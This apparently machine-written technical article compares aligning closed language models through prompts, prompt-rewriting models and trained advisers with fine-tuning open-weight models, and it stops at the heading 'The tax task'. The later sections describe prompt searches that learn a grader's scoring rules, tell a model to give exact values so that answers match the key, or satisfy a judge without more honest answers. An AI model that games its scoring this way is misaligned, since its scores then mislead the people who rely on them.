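# Aligning language models without access to their weights: steering closed models compared with fine-tuning open ones

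## What a developer can change with and without the weights

A large language model is a computer program that continues a piece of text, one fragment at a time. Companies that build these models into customer-service and hiring software usually want the answers to respect certain values, such as honesty towards customers or discretion about an applicant's health. Alignment is the work of bringing a model's behaviour into line with such values. The tools available to a company depend on whether it has access to the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how the model responds. With closed models, such as OpenAI's GPT-6, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, the provider keeps the weights, and customers' software can only send text and receive answers through an interface called an API. Anyone can download, run and retrain open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama and R1, from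 the Chinese company DeepSeek.

A developer who uses a closed model can change its input and choose what to do with its output. With access to the weights, the developer can also retrain the model. It is hard to compare the two approaches on a leading closed model because outsiders cannot freely retrain it. Most direct comparisons instead use small open-weight models, which the experimenters treat as closed for half of the experiment. Results from a model with seven billion weights may not carry over to a much larger one.

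### How a model produces text

Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies them by matrices, which are large grids of numbers, and mixes in information from earlier tokens. Those matrices contain nearly all of the model's weights, which stay the same from one request to the next. The vectors passed between layers, called activations or hidden states, change with every text.

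After the last layer the model outputs one score, a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the logit of token i, and T is the temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens the distribution. For a vocabulary of three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9% at T = 1, and about 87%, 12% and 2% at T = 0.5. A second setting, top-P, removes the least likely tokens. In an example from Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters*, tokens A, B and C have probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and a top-P of 0.5 leaves only A and B as candidates. Software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again for the next one. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities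 of its tokens.

An instruction to be honest enters the model as a sequence of tokens, like the user's question, and nothing in the generation loop marks it as a value. It works only by changing the activations and therefore the probabilities of the next token. Retraining changes the weight matrices used to process all later text.

### Four levels of access

With text-only access, a developer is limited to black-box methods, which require only sending text to the model and getting text back. The simplest is the system prompt, a set of standing instructions placed before the user's message. Developers can add worked examples to it or use an automatic search to find better wording. In a typical search, described by Nakajima, Kim and colleagues in *A Survey for LLM Tuning Methods*, a language model proposes candidate prompts, the developer's software scores each one on labelled data, and the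 model rephrases the highest-scoring ones for another round. Developers can also request several answers and keep the best, or pass an answer to a second model for checking.

Some APIs return token probabilities along with the text, which opens the way to grey-box methods. A developer can read the probabilities, for instance to see how close the model came to a different answer. A developer can also combine them with those of another model. In proxy-tuning, one of the methods that Sun, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *BBOX-ADAPTER*, review, researchers fine-tune a small open model, measure how far the tuning moved each of its logits, and add those differences to the large model's logits:

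z' = z_large + (z_small,tuned − z_small,untuned)

If tuning raised the small model's logit for the second of the three tokens above by 1, the large model's logits become 2, 2 and 0. The second token's probability then rises from 24% to about 47%, without any change to the large model's weights.

Researchers draw the boundary between these two levels differently. Nakajima and colleagues count GPT-3.5 and its successors as grey-box models because OpenAI disclosed log probabilities for them, while Sun and colleagues count GPT-3.5 as a black box. Nakajima and colleagues also use "grey-box" more broadly, for access to input vectors and layer states. That sense is of little help to someone renting a commercial model, for whom the practical meaning is access to token probabilities without the weights.

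A provider's fine-tuning service is the third level. The customer uploads training examples, and the provider trains a version of the model on them and hosts it. The weights change, but the customer never holds them. Sun and colleagues list three drawbacks: the provider hides most of the process, including which layers it trains; uploading the data can breach privacy, which rules the service out for some health records; and training costs far more than ordinary use. The tuned model is also tied to one version of the base model. Google Cloud, for example, tells customers that they cannot carry a tuned Gemini over to a newer version and must run a new tuning job. OpenAI is ending its own self-serve service, and its *Deprecations* page gives the timeline.

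A developer with full access to the weights can do everything above, and can also choose any training method and data, read the activations, and alter them while the model generates text. But the developer has to supply the hardware, and no provider monitors the model's use to catch problems that remain after training.

### Acting before, during and after generation

*A Survey on Training-free Alignment of Large Language Models* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2025) sorts training-free methods, which leave a model's weights unchanged, by when they act. When a method acts nearly determines whether a customer of a closed model can use it.

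Before generation, a developer can change only the input. URIAL, one method in the survey, gives a model with no alignment training a system prompt and three worked examples. OPO looks up the norms that apply to a case and inserts them into the prompt, so changing the norms requires only a new document. BPO rewrites the user's request into wording that the model handles better. Detectors block malicious requests. All of these methods work on closed models, but according to Pan and colleagues, they generalise poorly. A few examples cannot cover many situations, and a long prompt uses up space in the context window and may pull the answer off topic.

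The methods that act during generation change token probabilities, search among partial answers, or change the activations. The last of these is activation steering. In a common version, researchers run the model on texts that show a trait and on texts that lack it, and subtract the average activations of one set from those of the other. The difference is a vector v that points, roughly, towards the trait. While the model writes, their software adds a multiple of v to the activations at a chosen layer:

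h' = h + αv

The number α sets the strength of the steering. Steering changes no weights, so people tend to group it with prompting as a light alternative to training. **It does not work on a closed model**, because the customer cannot access h. Pan and colleagues also warn that changing the activations can damage the model's performance on unrelated tasks.

Pan and colleagues are right that activation steering is unusable on closed models, but marking every other method in this middle class as unusable too seems too sweeping. Whether a developer can change token probabilities depends on what the API returns and accepts, which varies by model. A search during generation can also work on whole sentences of plain text, without the closed model's weights or probabilities. In the method that Sun and colleagues propose, the closed model writes several candidates for the next sentence, a small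 trained model scores them, and the software keeps the best one and asks for the sentence after that.

Once the model has generated a text, the developer's software can filter it, ask the same model whether the text is harmful, choose among several complete answers, or send the text to a corrector. One corrector, Aligner, is a separate model trained to turn a first answer into a more helpful and less harmful one. All these methods work on closed models, but they add waiting time. The term "training-free" fits some of them only loosely, because Aligner itself must be trained, even though the main model is not.

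Pan and colleagues argue that training-free methods can match fine-tuning, and support this with a small trial on Llama 2 7B Chat. A form of activation steering had the best balance of safety and helpfulness in that trial. Developers using a closed model can't steer its activations, so part of the evidence doesn't apply to them.

### What the leading APIs expose in late 2026

According to its documentation, OpenAI gives developers a good deal of control. The reference page *Create chat completion* lists a temperature between 0 and 2, top-p, and log probabilities for up to 20 candidate tokens at each position. The logit bias setting adds a number between −100 and 100 to the logits of tokens the developer chooses, and values at the extremes ban a token or force it. One request can return up to 128 answers, and a moderation setting can score or block both the input and the output.

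According to the same page, support differs between models, and the strongest models support the least. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, it announced in its *Changelog* that the model accepts no custom temperature or top-P and returns no log probabilities. The November 17 entry for GPT-6.2 Astra does not announce the return of either. According to OpenAI's guide *Using GPT-6*, developers must remove these settings unless they turn off reasoning, the working text that a model writes before its answer. The cheaper GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Terra allow developers to turn it off, but GPT-6 Astra does not.

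Anthropic and Google have also restricted sampling settings. For Claude Fable 5.1, developers must set temperature to 1.0 or leave it unset, and set top-P to 0.99 or leave it unset, according to Amazon Web Services' *Claude Fable 5.1*. For the current model, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to omit the sampling settings. In July 2026 Google began ignoring custom values on two of its smaller models, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*. Google's migration guide for Gemini 4 tells developers to delete temperature and top-P from their requests, along with any request for more than one answer at a time.

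Google's *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning* once promoted token probabilities as a way to understand the model's choices. In August 2026, a developer on Google's forum, J_Kvt, asked why they were missing in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*. The reply was that the 3.x models no longer return them and that this was intended.

The loss of prefilling also affects search. Prefilling let developers write the opening of the model's answer and have the model continue from there. Claude Fable 5.2 returns an error when they try this, and Google tells developers to remove prefilled turns for Gemini 4. To build an answer sentence by sentence, developers now have to paste the unfinished text into the prompt and ask for a continuation, which the model may not supply cleanly.

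After a developer edits the system prompt partway through a conversation with Claude Fable 5.2, any request that includes the model's earlier reasoning fails by default. Continuing a conversation normally requires sending that reasoning back. The developer can leave it out, but Anthropic recommends this only as a temporary fix.

Almost no grey-box methods still work on the strongest closed models. They do work on some cheaper closed models with reasoning switched off, and on open-weight models, which developers could retrain instead. Most customers can steer the strongest closed models only through text and a few coarse controls, such as how much reasoning the model does and what format its answer takes. Google advises developers who want more predictable output to write explicit rules into the system instruction.

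### Changing the weights

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) starts from examples of the desired answers. For each prompt x and desired answer y, training software computes how probable the model makes each token of y, given the tokens before it, and adjusts the weights to reduce this loss:

L_SFT = −Σ_t log π_θ(y_t | x, y_<t)

The symbol π_θ stands for the model with weights θ. The loss falls as the desired answer becomes more probable. A company that wants a discreet hiring assistant would collect or write several hundred discreet answers and train the model on them. The model learns discretion from these examples and not from a definition, so if they are put together carelessly, it also learns whatever else they have in common.

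Adjusting every weight takes a great deal of memory. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a cheaper form of fine-tuning that leaves each original matrix W frozen and trains two thin matrices beside it:

W' = W + BA

Suppose W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, which makes 16,777,216 weights. If B is 4,096 by 8 and A is 8 by 4,096, together they hold 65,536 numbers, or one for every 256 in W. The inner dimension, here 8, is the rank, and it limits how complicated a change the training can make. B starts at zero, so the model begins training with its behaviour unchanged. After training, the developer can add BA into W permanently, or keep it as a small separate file and swap it for another. LoRA saves computation and storage, but it still requires access to the full weights, because the training software has to pass signals forwards and backwards through the whole model.

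For many values, people can more easily judge which of two answers is better than write the ideal one. Preference training uses these judgements. In the older method, engineers first train a reward model to predict them. The language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm, usually PPO, adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for drifting far from the original model.

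Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues at Stanford published in 2023, does without the separate reward model. For a prompt x, a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l, the loss is:

L_DPO = −log σ( β [ log( π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) ) − log( π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) ) ] )

π_ref is a frozen copy of the model from before training. The function σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e^−u) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β is a constant, often around 0.1, that governs how closely training holds the model to the copy. In words, the loss falls when training has raised the probability of the preferred answer, relative to its starting point, by more than that of the rejected one. At the start both ratios equal 1, their logarithms are 0, and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. If training makes the preferred answer about 150 times as probable as before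 and the rejected one 150 times less so, the bracket comes to about 10. With β at 0.1 the loss is then about 0.31.

The loss depends only on the gap between the preferred and rejected answers, so it can fall while the preferred answer becomes less probable, if the rejected answer's probability falls faster. The lost probability goes to answers that nobody judged. This is one reason to test a model after preference training on more than the pairs used to train it.

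### Whose values

Value compliance is the degree to which a model's answers follow the values it has been told or trained to follow. Strict compliance is the share of answers that follow every relevant value at once, and it can be much lower. For example, if a model follows each of ten values in 95% of its answers and its failures are independent, it follows all ten in only about 60% of them.

Both measures depend on whose values the experimenter has in mind, and the values of up to three parties may count. The provider first trains values into the weights. With a closed model, it also monitors the model in use. Anthropic's classifiers decline some requests to Claude Fable 5.2, and OpenAI's monitoring of GPT-6 Astra can stop a conversation for review. The deploying developer adds its own values through a system prompt or fine-tuning, and the user adds a third set in the request. OpenAI ranks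 the developer above the user, saying the model should follow the developer's instructions whatever the user writes.

Suppose a travel company builds a booking assistant on a rented model and instructs it to recommend only partner hotels. A user asks for the cheapest room in town, which is at a rival hotel. Naming the rival would serve the user and fit the provider's training for honesty, but it would break the company's rule. The answer would therefore fail a test based on the company's rules and pass one based on the provider's.

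Once a model's weights are open, its original maker can no longer see or block requests to it, but the values from the original training stay in the weights until somebody trains them out.

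## Optimised prompts compared with preference training and reinforcement learning

A developer who can change only the text sent to a model can still search for the text that works best. Two teams automated this search and compared the results with training that changes the weights. Black-Box Prompt Optimization (BPO), from 2023, was compared with the preference-training methods PPO and DPO, and GEPA, from 2025, was compared with reinforcement learning. Both teams reported that better prompts matched or beat training, though BPO only tied with DPO, and the training run that GEPA beat was fairly short.

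### Learning to rewrite prompts from preference data

PPO and DPO change the model using preference data, in which each prompt comes with a preferred and a rejected answer. *Black-Box Prompt Optimization* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses the same kind of data to change the prompt instead.

The data came from 15,000 records sampled from four public datasets, three with human preferences and one with GPT-4's. For each record, ChatGPT compared the two answers for correctness, helpfulness and harmlessness. It then rewrote the prompt so that a model would tend to give an answer like the preferred one. Filtering left about 14,400 pairs of original and improved prompts.

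The team then used supervised fine-tuning on these pairs to train a small model, Llama 2 7B Chat, to turn the original prompt into the improved one. Once trained, the model rewrites a user's prompt without comparing answers, and the developer's software sends the new prompt to the closed model. BPO therefore trains only a small model that the developer holds, and the same rewriter works for many closed models.

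In one of the team's examples, the rewriter turned "Generate a joke about cats and dogs" into a request for a joke with both animals in it, and added: "Be creative and provide a clear punchline. Remember to keep the joke harmless." It turned a question about how to hot-wire a car into one about car security. The closed model never receives the dangerous request, but the user gets an answer to a question they did not ask. Some rewrites were mistakes. The rewriter turned a prompt to open a discussion "about a given topic" into one about the future of artificial intelligence, and it sometimes altered the passage a user wanted summarised.

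Cheng and colleagues had a judge model compare each model's answer to the rewritten prompt with its answer to the original, using four test sets of 80 to 252 prompts. The table gives the win rate minus the loss rate, in percentage points, averaged over the four sets.

| Closed model | GPT-4 as judge | Claude as judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | +22.0 | +19.3 |
| text-bison (Google) | +20.5 | +14.3 |
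| Claude Instant 1.2 | +12.9 | +8.5 |
| GPT-4 | +10.1 | +9.2 |
| Claude 2 | +8.8 | +7.1 |

Every model gained on average, but the gains varied a lot between test sets. With GPT-4 as judge, GPT-4's gain was 28 points on one test set and between 2 and 6 on the other three. The judging may also favour BPO, because the GPT-4 judge was told to reward depth and detail, among other things, and BPO's rewriter often asks for more detail. The judge was also told not to favour long answers, but judge models do not reliably follow such instructions.

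The preference data seem to matter. When ChatGPT rewrote the prompts without having learned from preferences, GPT-3.5 Turbo's lead over its original answers was only 4.6 points.

The comparison with training required open weights, so the team used Vicuna, a 2023 chat model, in sizes of 7 and 13 billion weights. GPT-4 was again the judge.

| Comparison | Vicuna 7B | Vicuna 13B |
|---|---|---|
| PPO against the original model | +7.0 | +8.7 |
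| DPO against the original model | +20.4 | +18.1 |
| BPO against PPO | +13.8 | +7.9 |
| BPO against DPO | +0.2 | +0.9 |
| BPO and DPO together against DPO alone | +12.8 | +11.2 |

Cheng and colleagues conclude that BPO outperforms both PPO and DPO. The result for PPO is clear enough, although they trained with PPO for only one pass through the data. But BPO only ties with DPO, and even the tie depends on giving all four test sets equal weight, so that the smallest, with 80 questions, counts as much as the largest, with 252. BPO won on the smallest and lost on the largest. If every question counts equally, DPO leads by about 2.5 points on the smaller model and 1 point on the larger.

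The last row seems more useful to a developer with open weights. Rewritten prompts still helped a model already trained with DPO, so the gains from the two methods did not fully overlap.

The values that BPO passes on come from the people who labelled the public datasets, and partly from GPT-4. They would not help a travel company that wanted its assistant to recommend only partner hotels. The company would have to write that rule into a system prompt, or collect its own preference records and train a new rewriter.

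### How GEPA searches for a prompt

BPO rewrites every request. GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto, instead looks for one good standing prompt for a task, or a set of them for a system that calls the model in several steps. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, start with a short seed prompt, a set of training examples and a budget of rollouts. A rollout is one complete attempt by the model at a task, including any reasoning and searches along the way. The software keeps a pool of candidate prompts, which at first holds only the seed, and repeats these steps:

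1. It picks a prompt from the pool and runs the model with it on three training examples.
2. A scoring function gives each attempt a number and some feedback in words, such as a compiler's error message or a list of the documents that the model failed to find.
3. A language model reads the prompt, the record of the attempts and the feedback, reflects on what went wrong, and writes a new version of the prompt.
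4. The software tries the new version on the same three examples and discards it unless the score improves.
5. If the score does improve, the software runs the new prompt on a separate validation set and adds it to the pool.

When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the best average on the validation set.

The choice in the first step matters more than it might seem. An obvious rule is to keep improving the prompt with the best average, but the search then tends to get stuck on the first decent idea. GEPA keeps every prompt that is the best on at least one validation example, apart from any that another prompt matches or beats throughout. This is the Pareto set. Suppose three prompts have these scores on four examples:

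| | Example 1 | Example 2 | Example 3 | Example 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.55 |
| Prompt B | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.68 |
| Prompt C | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.40 |

GEPA picks a prompt at random, in proportion to the number of examples on which each prompt leads, so it picks A half the time and B and C a quarter of the time each. Always picking the best prompt would mean choosing B every time. Prompt C is poor overall, but it may contain an instruction that the others lack. On four tasks with the open-weight model Qwen3 8B, GEPA's selection method raised the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 for always picking the best prompt.

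The finished prompts can be long and specific. For a system that answers questions by searching Wikipedia twice, the seed prompt was only an instruction to write a search query from the question and a summary of the first search. The final version filled most of a page, with a note that the first search usually covers only one part of the question, an instruction not to paraphrase the question, and examples. In one example, the summary has the population of a small parish but the question is about the surrounding region, so the model should search for the region.

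### What GRPO does with the same attempts

The rival method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), is a form of reinforcement learning that researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024. It also starts by letting the model attempt tasks, but it uses the scores to change the weights. For each problem the model writes a group of G answers, and a scoring function gives answer i a reward r_i. Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning, Fast and Slow*, write the advantage of each answer as:

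A_i = (r_i − r̄) / (σ + ε)

r̄ and σ are the average and standard deviation of the rewards in the group, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Suppose the model writes four answers and only the first is correct, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The correct answer has an advantage of about 1.73, and each wrong one has an advantage of about −0.58. Training makes every token of the correct answer more probable and every token of the wrong ones less probable, in proportion to these numbers.

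Comparing answers within a group avoids the need to train a second network to estimate how good an answer should be, as PPO normally requires. But if all four answers fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. Even when some succeed, the model learns only that one answer was better than another, not why. Agrawal and colleagues argue that GEPA needs fewer attempts because a sentence about which document was missing provides far more information than a zero.

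### Results on six tasks

Agrawal and colleagues ran both prompt optimisation and GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, on Qwen3 8B. GRPO used 24,000 rollouts on each task. Scores are percentages on test questions that neither method had trained on.

| Task | What the model must do | Before | GRPO | GEPA | GEPA's rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Answer questions that need several Wikipedia articles | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
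| HoVer | Find the articles needed to check a claim | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| IFBench | Obey exact rules about the form of an answer | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| PUPA | Get help from an outside model without leaking personal data | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| AIME-2025 | Solve competition mathematics | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
| LiveBench-Math | Solve mixed mathematics problems | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
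| Average | | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 | 3,936 |

GEPA's average is 6 points above GRPO's, but more than nine-tenths of that lead comes from HotpotQA and HoVer, the two tasks that involve searching Wikipedia. On the other four, GEPA's average lead is under one point. In both search tasks, GEPA received feedback listing the documents the system had missed, so one would expect feedback in words to help most there. GRPO won by 6 points on AIME-2025, but that test has only 30 questions, each asked five times, so the margin is equivalent to fewer than two questions.

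GEPA also worked on GPT-4.1 Mini, a closed model that GRPO could not train without access to its weights. GEPA raised the average score over the same tasks from 53.0 to 65.2. Prompts it had evolved on Qwen3 8B raised the average from 53.0 to 62.0 without further search, so a developer could do most of the prompt search on a small open-weight model and then use the prompts on a closed one.

### Rollouts as a measure of cost

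Agrawal and colleagues also report that GEPA used up to 35 times fewer rollouts than GRPO. That figure comes from IFBench, where GEPA found its best prompt after 678 rollouts. But the search continued to 3,593 rollouts, since nobody could have known at 678 that it would find nothing better. Over the whole search, GEPA used between 3.4 and 13 times fewer rollouts than GRPO, depending on the task, and about 6 times fewer on average.

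A rollout count is most informative when the attempts themselves take up most of the time or money, for example when each one involves a slow simulation or a paid search service. The count excludes calls to the model that reflects and writes new prompts, and it doesn't measure running time. According to *Batching the Reflective Optimization Loop* (2026), a run of GEPA can take hours because each step waits for the one before it, whereas GRPO can generate a whole batch of attempts at once. The count also omits the cost that a long prompt adds to every later request, while a retrained model can work with a short one. However, GRPO needs graphics processors with enough memory for training, and GEPA needs only an API. Running GEPA on all six tasks with GPT-4.1 Mini cost $86.

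### How strong the reinforcement learning was

After 24,000 attempts with GRPO, the model had gained one point on HotpotQA and lost one on IFBench. It hardly improved even on the tasks it was trained on, so the training run may have been too short.

The training settings also suggest that the GRPO baseline may have been undertrained. Each of the 500 training steps used four problems with twelve attempts each, and training updated only a rank-16 LoRA. The software accumulated gradients for 20 steps before each update, which, taken literally, means that the weights changed only 25 times. Agrawal and colleagues note that recent work with GRPO typically uses up to hundreds of thousands of rollouts. They did try several values for the main settings, and they also trained all the weights on a simpler version of HoVer, where GEPA kept a similar lead.

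Tiwari, Agrawal and colleagues have since published a tougher comparison. They trained the same Qwen3 8B with 256 rollouts per step, using a related algorithm with the same group-relative advantage. The tasks included CodeIO, in which the model predicts the output of a piece of code, and a harder version of HoVer.

| Method | CodeIO | HoVer-hard |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 22.8% | 2.6% |
| GEPA prompt only | 30.2% | 10.1% |
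| Reinforcement learning only | 41.4% | 19.7% |
| GEPA first, then reinforcement learning | 41.5% | 19.3% |
| The two in alternation | 43.7% | 22.9% |

Reinforcement learning performed much better in this experiment. The CodeIO figure comes from step 1,100, when the model had made about 280,000 attempts, nearly twelve times as many as in the GEPA experiment. The tasks differ, so these results do not directly correct the earlier table, but both experiments are consistent with prompt search learning more from a few thousand attempts and reinforcement learning overtaking it by a few hundred thousand.

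Starting with a good prompt did not change the final result of long training, presumably because the model eventually learned what the prompt would have provided. It did help to alternate between the two methods, with GEPA searching every few steps for new prompts that suited the partly trained model and training then continuing with those prompts. On HoVer-hard, the model scored about 11% with either the new weights or the new prompts alone, and 21% with both. On mathematics, nearly all the improvement came from the weights. Combining the methods this way requires access to the weights, so that access was an advantage on hard tasks with a clear score.

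### What the instruction and privacy tasks measure

Most of these tasks test skill. Two come closer to value compliance.

IFBench tests whether a model follows instructions such as answering only with yes or no, or mentioning a certain word at least three times. Its 58 kinds of rule do not occur in the training data, so it shows whether a method makes the model better at following instructions in general. Neither method improved Qwen3 8B's score much. GEPA gained 1.7 points, equivalent to five of the 294 test prompts. A variant of GEPA that also merges prompts from different lines of the search dropped to 28.2%, well below the unoptimised system's score. On GPT-4.1 Mini, the standard version of GEPA gained 5 points.

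A model that cannot follow a rule about word counts will probably not follow a prompt about values either, so a low score is a bad sign. A high score is less informative, because a program can check whether a word occurs three times but not whether an answer is honest, and because a model that obeys every instruction will also obey harmful ones.

PUPA tests privacy, which most people would call a value. A trusted model receives a user's private request, writes a version of it for a more powerful outside model that the user doesn't trust, and then uses the reply to answer the user. The score combines the quality of the final answer with how much personal information reached the outside model. GEPA raised the score from 80.8 to 91.9 on the open model Qwen3 8B, where it beat GRPO, and from 78.6 to 94.5 on GPT-4.1 Mini. This is good evidence that an optimised prompt can make a model more discreet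 when discretion is clearly defined and a program can measure it.

The combined score lets a system make up for a leak with a better answer, whereas strict compliance would require both a good answer and no leak in the same case. The test also has no users who try to persuade the model to leak information. BPO's win rates are weak evidence about values, because a judge may prefer an answer overall for its detail or style.

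### Do larger models gain less?

BPO's gains in 2023 were largest on the weaker closed models. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Black-Box Prompt Optimization* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether prompt optimisation still works on much larger models. It applied BPO, EvoPrompt and ProTeGi to DeepSeek V3, which has 671 billion weights, and to Gemini 2.0 Flash. The tasks were to classify film reviews and news stories, summarise chats and simplify sentences.

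The gains were tiny, averaging 0.86% for DeepSeek V3 and 1.16% for Gemini 2.0 Flash on the two classification tasks, and 1.04% and 2.03% on the two writing tasks. These are relative changes, so the differences in points are often smaller. For example, EvoPrompt raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy on film reviews from 56.0% to 56.6%, which is three more reviews classified correctly out of 500. BPO made both models slightly worse at classifying news.

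Zhou and colleagues then ran EvoPrompt on the Qwen 2.5 family, from 7 to 72 billion weights. On film reviews, the relative gain fell from 12% for the smallest Qwen model to 5.9% for the largest, and it was 1.1% for DeepSeek V3. They call this pattern an inverse scaling law. They suggest that small models benefit from hints that large ones don't need, such as being told that the text is a news article.

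The pattern is plausible, but "law" seems too strong for one method tested on one family of models. DeepSeek V3 was added at the end, but it differs from Qwen in much more than size. The tasks also left little for an optimiser to discover. Most of the improved prompts only lightly reworded the originals, for example by replacing "identify" with "determine", and a strong model would be expected to react little to a synonym. GEPA's prompts, by contrast, contain information about the task that the model could not have guessed, and GPT-4.1 Mini gained more from them than Qwen3 8B did.

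### Results on newer models

Results from 2026 are mixed, and model size does not explain them well. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues, 2026) tested six optimisers, including GEPA, with eight models on chess puzzles. Four of the eight models improved significantly. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite gained the most, from 26.3% to 33.9%. GPT-4o Mini, the weakest model, gained nothing, and neither did Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.6 Luna. One optimiser lowered Luna's score from 31.7% to 23.2%. Four may be a slight overcount, because the team did not correct for making nearly fifty comparisons, and DeepSeek V4 Pro improved significantly with only one of the six optimisers.

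Small models don't always benefit either. In *Influence of Prompt Engineering on Small Language Models for Guarded Query Routing* (2026), GEPA did not produce the best score for any of seven small models. Adding worked examples to the prompt was the most effective method.

There is little evidence on the strongest closed models. *Compile as Hypothesis* (Yang and Li, 2026) tested several optimisers on GPT-6 and Qwen3.8 Flash, and found no gain beyond the noise on Qwen3.8 Flash. That model already solved all 60 problems in a mathematics test, and on 190 hard science questions GEPA ran for 28 rounds without finding a prompt worth keeping. Yang and Li's explanation is that a prompt can correct a misunderstanding about what the task requires but cannot supply knowledge the model lacks.

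On GPT-6, though, GEPA raised the score on a financial analysis task from 0.70 to 0.84. Part of the new prompt reconstructed the scoring rules, which GEPA had inferred from feedback on failed attempts. When Yang and Li deleted that part, the score fell to 0.81, so about a quarter of the gain came from learning the scoring rules and the rest from clearer instructions. Their main tests used only 20 examples, too few to rule out modest gains elsewhere or to measure this one precisely.

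In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026), GEPA similarly raised a DeepSeek reasoning model's score on 500 mathematics problems from 85.2% to 90.8%. The prompt told the model, among other things, to give exact values instead of decimals, which turned near misses into matches with the answer key. The score may therefore have risen without the model getting any better at mathematics.

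Even a very capable model cannot guess a company's own values, so a prompt that spells them out should stay useful as models improve. But if a judge model scores the answers against a list of criteria, the search for a better prompt may find wording that satisfies the judge without making the answers more honest or discreet. A developer can partly guard against this by reading the prompt, which is in plain language, whereas changes to weights are much harder to inspect.

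Prompts can also fit their training examples too closely. In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026), GEPA optimised the prompt of an agent that carries out tasks on a computer, first on one set of tasks and then on another. The prompt grew from 5 lines to 103 and then to 195, and much of it was lessons about particular tasks. The prompt optimised on the first set made the agent worse on the second.

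Moving a prompt to another model is just as uncertain. Lesort and colleagues took the prompts optimised for seven of their models and tried each one on the seven other models. Results improved in 31 of the 49 combinations and got worse in 16. The prompt that had helped Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite so much made results worse on five of the seven others. Developers who use a closed model have to expect to move their prompts, because providers retire old versions.

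The provider can also change how it runs a model without changing the model's name. Yang and Li sent an identical prompt to the same service twice, 48 hours apart, and the score on the science questions fell from 0.87 to 0.65. They traced the drop to a temporary change on the provider's side. In other tests, a gateway that was supposed to pass their requests to GPT-6 sent some of them to a different model during outages. They noticed only because they had logged the model name returned with every answer.

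## A small trained model that advises a closed one

BPO's rewriter learned from preference records others had collected, and GEPA writes a single prompt for all inputs. *How to Train Your Advisor* (Asawa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) introduces Advisor Models, a method that trains a small open-weight model to write new advice for each input. The closed model reads the advice along with the task and writes the answer. Training changes only the adviser's weights. Asawa, Zhu and colleagues presented the method at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026. Earlier methods include *Matryoshka Pilot*, in which an open-weight controller splits a task into parts for a closed model.

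### How the adviser learns

In the basic version, the adviser writes a few sentences about the task, and the closed model answers with those sentences in its prompt. During training, the adviser writes several pieces of advice for each task, typically eight, and the closed model answers once with each. A scoring function then gives each answer a reward, regardless of how sensible the advice looks, and GRPO makes the tokens of the more successful advice more probable.

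In one task, the closed model writes reviews for named users who each prefer a certain length, which the prompt does not mention. If the user prefers P words and the review has L words, the reward is:

r = 1 / (1 + |L − P| / P)

Suppose a user wants a 10-word review, and four pieces of advice lead to reviews of 500, 200, 100 and 20 words. The rewards are 0.02, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.5. All four reviews are too long, but the last piece of advice has an advantage of about 1.7 and the other three have negative advantages, so the adviser learns to recommend shorter reviews for that user.

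The training software needs no gradient from the closed model. Write π_θ(a | x) for the probability that an adviser with weights θ gives advice a on task x, and R(x, a) for the average reward of the closed model's answers to x with that advice. Training tries to raise the expected reward:

J(θ) = Σ_a π_θ(a | x) R(x, a)

R depends on the closed model's weights but not on θ, so it acts as a constant when the software differentiates:

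∇J(θ) = E[ R(x, a) ∇ log π_θ(a | x) ]

The gradient on the right is taken with respect to the adviser's weights, which the developer holds. The developer can estimate R by calling the API and scoring the answer. This doesn't require token probabilities or sampling settings, so the method still works with the newest closed models, which no longer provide them.

The estimate is noisy because the closed model may do well despite bad advice or badly despite good advice. Asawa and colleagues considered averaging over several answers for each piece of advice, but that would have required more API calls than they could afford.

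### Advising on a first attempt, or during a long task

For harder problems, the team had the closed model make a first attempt, the adviser comment on it, and the closed model revise it. The adviser then only has to check an answer, which is easier than anticipating what could go wrong. Each request needs two calls to the closed model instead of one, although during training the developer can save and reuse the first attempts.

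In the multi-turn version, the closed model works as an agent and the adviser comments repeatedly. In the team's software task, the adviser gave new advice after seeing the results of every five actions. The team also tried letting the agent choose when to request advice, but it hardly ever did.

### The tax task

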